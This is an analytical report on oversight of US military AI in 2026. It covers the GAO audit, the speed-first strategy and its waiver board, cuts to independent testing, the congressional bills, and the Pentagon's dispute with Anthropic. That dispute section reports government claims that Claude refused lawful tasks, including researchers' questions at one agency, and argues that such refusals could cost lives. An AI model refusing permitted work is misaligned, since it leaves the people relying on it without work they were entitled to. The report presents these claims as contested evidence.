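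In practice, the service is the first to judge whether a change needs a new review, as it is with exemptions. A new review requires two approvals and would be very hard to finish within the enemy's 21-day cycle, so the service has a strong reason to decide that the change is small.

### What auditors found in October 2026

All these rules depend on people in each programme who know that monitoring is their job. The best public evidence on whether programmes have such people is a GAO report published on 14 October 2026, although it covers military AI in general, not only weapons. GAO surveyed officials at ten components of the department, and each component answered for one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies for defence intelligence,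 geospatial intelligence and threat reduction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. One would equip the Army's planned XM30 infantry vehicle with sensors that detect and track drones, according to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian news report.

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven officials expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether to expect it. Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, six guidelines from a 2021 memorandum on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

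A hazard analysis is meant to identify risks, as six of the offices did. The four that found none are arguably more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or had barely begun. All ten components had taken at least one step towards applying the governance tenet, and nine had set up, or started to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

The three "don't know" answers may also have come from officials whose systems are years from fielding and who do not yet have a plan for monitoring them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring needs recorders, storage and a way of getting data off the aircraft, which are cheaper to design in at the start than to add later. The consequences of having no plan also depend on whether the project is a weapon. Czyz pointed out that the tenets are only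 a memorandum, not a department instruction, whereas the weapons directive requires monitoring for any project that is a weapon.

GAO describes the survey as nongeneralizable, meaning its results can't be extended to all 378 of the department's reported AI projects. GAO took one project from each of ten components instead of drawing projects at random from the whole list, so each component counted equally no matter how many projects it had. Even a random sample of ten would give only a rough estimate. If three out of ten officials did not know about monitoring, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Officials also told GAO that the real number of projects was probably higher than 378.

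The survey also predates the department's January 2026 strategy of prioritising speed. GAO ran it from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so the answers do not show what effect that strategy has had.

The Air Force told GAO that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Testers who cannot see what a contractor changed in an update cannot tell which old results still hold, so they would have to repeat every test or take the contractor's word. The department's directive requires the technologies and data sources in its weapons to be transparent to "relevant personnel" and open to audit by them. Programmes can secure that access in their contracts, but Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that officials working on Maven, the targeting software, found it hard to determine what data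 and intellectual property rights they would need. The Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified systems.

### The office that was supposed to help

The Responsible AI Division, part of the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer, is meant to help programmes with such problems. Officials told GAO that its task is to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

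Only three of the division's ten posts were filled in February 2026. That April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 plan for putting its AI principles into practice were unfinished.

A working council is supposed to let components share solutions, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials setting up their own oversight had trouble finding out what other components did, and the Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its share of the 2022 plan. The survey took place almost entirely within this gap, which may account for some of the uncertainty in the answers. The council has met again since, but it has no charter specifying who does what or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon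 complained more broadly that the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Officer issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email, but a GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October. EconoTimes reports that GAO set no completion date.

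Agreement may not lead to new staff, because officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. These are to specify which organisations handle which parts of its collaboration on AI, and to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. Until it identifies that workforce, the department cannot easily tell how many of its people could re-test a classifier. In August 2024, it planned to finish assigning job codes for this purpose by September 2026 if it got more money. GAO noted that the department had provided no further information as of September 2025.

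## Weighing safety against speed

Officials often have to decide whether to use a system before the evidence is complete. In its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense gives the example of a system that commanders badly want for a coming combat operation. The system has behaved in unintended ways several times, and testers have not tried it in some of the conditions it will meet, but sending it at once could save lives. The department asks whether using it would be ethical and leaves the question open.

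Suppose the system is the escort jet, which twice locked on to a friendly tanker in early trials but never fired. Engineers corrected the software, and the new version has completed 120 of its 299 planned trials without a failure. The remaining 179 trials would take six weeks, but the fighters leave in one week.

The official in charge could skip the remaining trials so that the squadron gets the jet on time, but the squadron would then know less about the jet. The 120 trials completed without a failure rule out a failure probability of about 2.5% or more, at 95% confidence. Completing all 299 without a failure would rule out 1% or more.

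The official could instead order the same trials at a faster pace, with more aircraft and longer hours. That loses no evidence, but it takes money, test ranges and people. Flying 179 flights in a week means about 26 a day. Testing faster is easy to confuse with testing less, because both deliver the jet sooner.

The missing evidence matters less if the jet's use is restricted. The squadron could accept the jet with defensive mode switched off, so that the pilot selects every target, or use that mode only over ocean that tankers and airliners avoid. Certifying one task at a time restricts use in the same way.

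An official can also accept the risk openly by signing for it, recording which conditions are untested, and setting a date to test them. Signing doesn't make the jet safer, but pilots then know what they are relying on, and investigators can identify who accepted the risk if the jet shoots down a tanker.

The squadron could combine these options by taking the jet in assisted mode, with a signed record of the risk, while testers fly the missing trials at home. Whether the squadron should also use defensive mode depends heavily on where the jet will fly.

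Suppose the fighters will fly 1,000 sorties in the six weeks and lose five pilots without defensive mode or three with it. Up to two more pilots would then die if commanders wait. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the software still has a serious fault, which would lead the jet to shoot down one friendly or civilian aircraft before commanders grounded it. If that aircraft is a tanker with a crew of four, the expected loss from using the mode now is 0.4 lives, and using it looks better than waiting. If it is an airliner with 150 people aboard, the expected loss is 15 lives, and waiting is much better, even though the jet and the test results are the same.

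The calculation gives every death equal weight, although the pilots chose a dangerous job and the airline passengers did not. Its inputs are also invented. A real official would have to use the same incomplete tests to estimate both the 10% and the number of pilots saved.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. He writes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, a term AI researchers generally use for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. In a weapon, a poor match can cause an unintended engagement.

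The sentence applies to very different systems. One of the strategy's seven priority projects gives generative AI to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents to support battle decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A chatbot's bad summary of a meeting is easy to correct, so releasing the chatbot early is probably right, but a mistaken missile launch cannot be undone. The weapons directive bases the amount of testing on the consequences of an error, whereas the strategy applies the same general judgement to all systems.

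Hegseth also ordered the department to eliminate "blockers", and his list includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. This could mean speeding up testing by removing whatever delays it, such as a shortage of ranges. It could also mean treating the tests themselves as blockers and doing less testing. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" favours the second reading because it implies that the items before it inhibit fielding too.

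His speech three days later at SpaceX's launch site in Texas left the same doubt. He said barriers to testing are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and is overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive requirements that are not in statute and refer other obstacles to higher officials for immediate decision. Hegseth told the department to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war".

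The strategy also changes what managers are rewarded for. The priority projects must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Vendors must be able to get their newest models to the department within 30 days of public release, and the department will make this a primary criterion when it buys models. The public text does not require monthly figures for errors, near misses or accidents. If a manager delays the escort jet by a month to investigate a fault, the next report will show the delay but not any accident it prevented.

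*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that speed and readiness for integration will matter as much as a company's past performance. Contractors therefore have incentives similar to those of the department's own managers.

The strategy includes learning from users, and Hegseth wants their feedback within days instead of years. That could improve safety, because soldiers find faults that engineers miss. But users can only report the faults they notice, and a pilot who would report a frozen display probably wouldn't notice that the classifier had become slightly worse at recognising tankers.

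Emil Michael is the under secretary in charge of the board. DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) describes how Hegseth's January orders put six organisations under Michael, including the Chief Digital and AI Office and the centre that manages the department's test resources. He also oversees developmental testing. Having one person responsible for both speed and testing could help, since Michael can move money and test ranges to a programme that needs its tests done sooner. But it also makes the official who can waive a test responsible for how fast the system is fielded. The strategy does not reserve a place on the board for the operational test director.

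### What the board can waive

The board cannot override an act of Congress, but most of the safeguards on an autonomous weapon are the department's own rules.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Can the department waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| An operational test director who reports to the secretary and to Congress | Statute | No, though the department can shrink the office |
| Notice to Congress when officials waive senior review | Statute (fiscal 2026) | No |
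| Annual report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons, until 2029 | Statute (fiscal 2025) | No |
| Obedience to the law of war | Treaties and US law | No |
| Senior review of certain autonomous weapons | Weapons directive | Yes, for urgent military need |
| Realistic testing, operator training and monitoring | Weapons directive | Apparently |
| Legal review of each weapon | Department directives | Apparently |
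| Hazard analysis, with a named official accepting the risk | Military standard and engineering instruction | Apparently |

Federal law has also long required major programmes to complete operational testing before full production. The law does not stop a unit from using a few prototypes in war, and it may not cover smaller programmes.

The table uses "apparently" because the strategy covers non-statutory requirements in general and does not mention the weapons directive. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review and provides no waiver for testing. But the secretary signed the strategy and outranks the deputy, so a programme office could argue that the board's power extends to the directive's testing rules.

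The board could perhaps excuse the escort jet from some of its tests without Congress being told, because the law on notification concerns waivers of senior review. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions, give reasons or set an expiry date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board mostly removes duplicate paperwork or sometimes removes a test that would have found a fault.

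### Fewer independent testers

Even a test office that Congress requires needs staff to do its work. The 2025 cuts reduced the operational test director's office from 126 positions to 45 by that September. The department's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

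By contrast, the administration wants to spend more on the weapons themselves. It has asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, though Congress has not agreed to the full amount.

An office with about a third of its former posts has to cover fewer programmes, spend less time on each, or make programmes wait. Delays slow fielding, while less scrutiny leaves an official evaluating the escort jet with less independent advice. The cuts also make it harder to speed up testing, because that requires more testers.

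The best defence of the cuts is that the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, so a central office repeats some of their work. Removing real duplication would save time without losing evidence. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. The harm from weakening the central office will be hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that a stronger one would have prevented.

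### Letting results decide

In September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt to get autonomous and robotic weapons into use faster and to lead to a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The trade publication MeriTalk reports on a letter of 19 October from Max Strasiser and Owen West, whom Hegseth had chosen in January to lead the Defense Innovation Unit: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale." Combatant commanders will get more freedom to choose weapons that suit their region, and robotics companies will work directly with military units.

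This has advantages over choosing weapons from brochures and slides. Soldiers find out early whether a drone works in mud or under jamming, and the department can drop a failing product before buying thousands. West and Strasiser promised that nobody would declare systems ready "on paper". Engineers may learn more about common failures from a few weeks with a combat unit than from a year of meetings.

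Competitions are much worse at revealing rare and serious errors. In an earlier example, the escort jet fired on 95% of hostile aircraft and 0.5% of friendly or civilian ones under its permissive setting, and on 70% and 0.1% under its strict setting. Suppose two companies enter the same jet in an exercise with 40 hostile and 40 friendly aircraft, and each chooses a different setting. On average, the permissive jet fires on 38 hostile aircraft and the strict one fires on 28. The permissive jet also has an 82% chance of finishing the exercise without firing on a friendly aircraft. It will probably win with a clean record, and the department will then buy the version that is five times as likely to fire on a friendly aircraft.

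Organisers can reduce this problem by including many more friendly and civilian aircraft than hostile ones, heavily penalising each wrong shot, and counting every time a jet locks on to the wrong aircraft. Such near misses are more common than wrong shots, so counting them reveals a difference between two systems sooner.

Using combat as a test also puts the people near a system at risk before anyone can judge how it performs in combat. Combat records are incomplete. A unit knows when its drone failed to launch, but may never learn that the vehicle it destroyed was carrying civilians. Combat results are a poor substitute for testing, though they are valuable evidence about a weapon that has already passed its tests. The October letter does not give a start date for operational testing.

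### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's $200 million contract with Anthropic, signed in July 2025, raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict the use of its product. Negotiations over the terms of use later failed. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the department would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

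In February 2026 Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to remove the limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

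Michael made the department's case on CNBC on 20 November, arguing that weapons developers are part of its supply chain, so a company that won't let them use its software is a risk to that chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits described in accounts of the negotiations, and the published reports do not explain the difference.

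The department's stronger argument is about reliability. It told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. This is a legitimate safety concern, because in the escort jet's hazard analysis, the software's failure to order a missile launch can be as deadly as ordering one wrongly. The department's supporters could also argue that voters can remove the politicians who decide how the country uses force, but not a company's executives.

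Anthropic argues that the law was written for hostile suppliers, and that nobody has shown it to be one. In its October petition, it warns that the appeals court's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the wider fear that the department could punish any US company for refusing its demands.

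Safety is also an argument for keeping such a model out of fully autonomous weapons, whoever imposes the limit. The department still has no settled procedures for testing generative models, so officials have no good way to show that a weapon controlled by one is safe enough.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the two designations. She found that it went beyond the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

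On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore held that the department did not have to show bad intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access or change the model afterwards. It also treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law, too, requires malicious intent.

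The evidence about Claude's reliability was limited. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

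The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. Their ruling does not establish how often Claude would refuse a lawful order, nor does the California ruling establish that Anthropic's limits are wise.

As of December, the appeals court's ruling lets the department keep excluding Anthropic's products, while the California injunction blocks the other designation. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", although the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks failed.

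Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

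The January strategy is meant to prevent similar disputes. It gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can no longer forbid a use on the grounds that the model is unreliable at it. The remaining limits are the law, which can permit untested uses, and the department's own rules, many of which the Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive.

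A contract could leave the department to decide whether to put a model in a weapon, while requiring the supplier to disclose the conditions in which the model performs badly or refuses tasks. It could also require the supplier to warn the department when an update changes those conditions. The official making the decision needs that information more than a promise that every lawful use is allowed.

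### How strong is the case for speed?

The best argument for speed is that delay also kills people. If the escort jet works, fighters fly without it for every month it spends in testing. Slow tests can also produce outdated results. If an enemy changes its decoys every three weeks, a ten-week test will end with results for decoys the enemy no longer uses. When the department counts accidents caused by haste, it should include losses from delay in the same assessment.

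This argument assumes that the jet works, which the tests are meant to establish. An untested jet might save two pilots, or it might save none and distract the pilot who has to watch it. The case for haste is therefore strongest when testers have already shown that a system is useful and are waiting only for evidence about unusual conditions, and much weaker for a new system whose benefits its maker has only forecast.

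A related argument for speed is that the US is competing with other countries, in what Hegseth describes as a military AI race that will last for the foreseeable future. If an adversary fields thousands of capable drones first, the US could lose a war or fail to deter one, and far more people would die than from a few wrong shots. But fielding early only helps if the weapons work against that adversary. An enemy who finds an untested weakness in a widely used classifier can exploit it in every jet at once, so competing successfully also requires testing against a clever opponent.

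Uncrewed aircraft offer a better reason to move quickly. The YFQ-42A crash in April hurt nobody, but a similar crash in a crewed prototype would have endangered the pilot. Testers can fly uncrewed jets closer to their limits, find faults sooner and accept the loss of some aircraft. This justifies bolder testing, but not fielding the aircraft with fewer tests. Uncrewed vehicles can also still endanger people nearby, such as the towboat captain whose vessel a drone boat capsized.

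Safety work can save time. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that a prominent accident, even in a test, could make people reject autonomous systems that the military needs, and that an impatient "fail fast" culture produces fragile systems that fail dangerously. Suppose a shortcut saves the escort jet programme two months but carries a 20% chance of an accident that would ground the fleet for a year. The expected delay is 2.4 months, so on average the shortcut loses time. With a 10% chance, it would save time on average. Early testing improves those odds because engineers can correct a fault more cheaply before it is in every aircraft, but it is little help to a commander whose operation starts next week.

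Waivers are harder to judge. Rare waivers are better than weakening a rule for everyone, because the normal standard stays in place and someone has to justify each departure. But if a board grants them every month, meeting the standard can become the exception. Each waiver may look reasonable because the board considers only the risk that one adds. If each adds a 2% chance of a serious accident, and the risks are independent, 50 waivers create a 64% chance of at least one such accident.

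A waiver would be safer if it named the missing test, the person accepting the risk and the deadline for completing the test, and if it expired at that deadline. The board should also see the running total of waivers. These changes would still allow urgent deployments but would make it harder to forget that evidence is missing. That is a danger given that three out of ten officials in the recent audit did not know whether anyone would monitor their system.

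The case for testing faster is much stronger than the case for testing less. The department could speed up testing by paying for more testers, ranges and simulators, but the cuts to the operational test office do the opposite. When an operation cannot wait for full testing, restricting the system to the tasks it has passed tests on usually preserves much of the benefit.

### Proposals in Congress

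If Congress put the main safeguards into law, the board could no longer waive them. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act on 8 June 2026. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that largely follows their bill, and the Republican majority accepted the text, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

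The bill by Coons and Reed borrows much of its language from the weapons directive, but it would change how reviews work:

| | Weapons directive | Coons and Reed's bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three senior officials at each review | The under secretary for research and engineering, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
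| How long approval lasts | No expiry date | Three years |
| Waivers | The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need | No general waiver, but the under secretary can waive an updated legal review in a conflict or for a compelling national interest |
| Testing of exempt weapons | Required | Not required by the bill |

The expiry date is a clear improvement because the escort jet's software, enemies and missions could all change within three years, and at present its approval would continue anyway. Weapons that the directive exempted from review would also have to be reviewed, unless the bill exempts them too. Reviewing prototypes could catch design mistakes earlier, but it might slow the cheap experiments from which engineers learn the most.

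Other parts of the bill are weaker than the current policy. The bill would replace three decision-makers with one, the same under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board. Its exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles keeps the vague word "defending". Exempt weapons would not have to go through the bill's reviews or meet its testing requirements. The directive still requires tests for these weapons, but the department is rewriting it under orders to remove unnecessary barriers.

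The bill would also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary concludes from a review that it is safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The exemption is sensible in principle, since a human supervisor sometimes adds little protection. But it would require a fair comparison between the two kinds of system, and few programmes have the data to make one.

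The committee's draft adds requirements that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful proposal, because it would show whether fast fielding was causing harm and let one programme learn from another's mistakes. The draft would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

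Both the bill and the committee's draft make the operational test director responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The bill applies this to every covered system, whichever purchasing route the military uses. The director's office, with 45 positions and a much smaller budget, could not do this properly unless Congress also restored its staff.

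None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong protections in the final text. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes negotiators still working on a combined version, and they do not appear to have published one by early December.

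The elections of 3 November made the outcome less certain. Democrats won both chambers, and Republicans want to secure their priorities before handing over control, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If the current Congress does not finish the bill, the next one will have to start again after it convenes on 3 January 2027. Reed, who co-wrote the autonomous weapons proposal, would then be in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).
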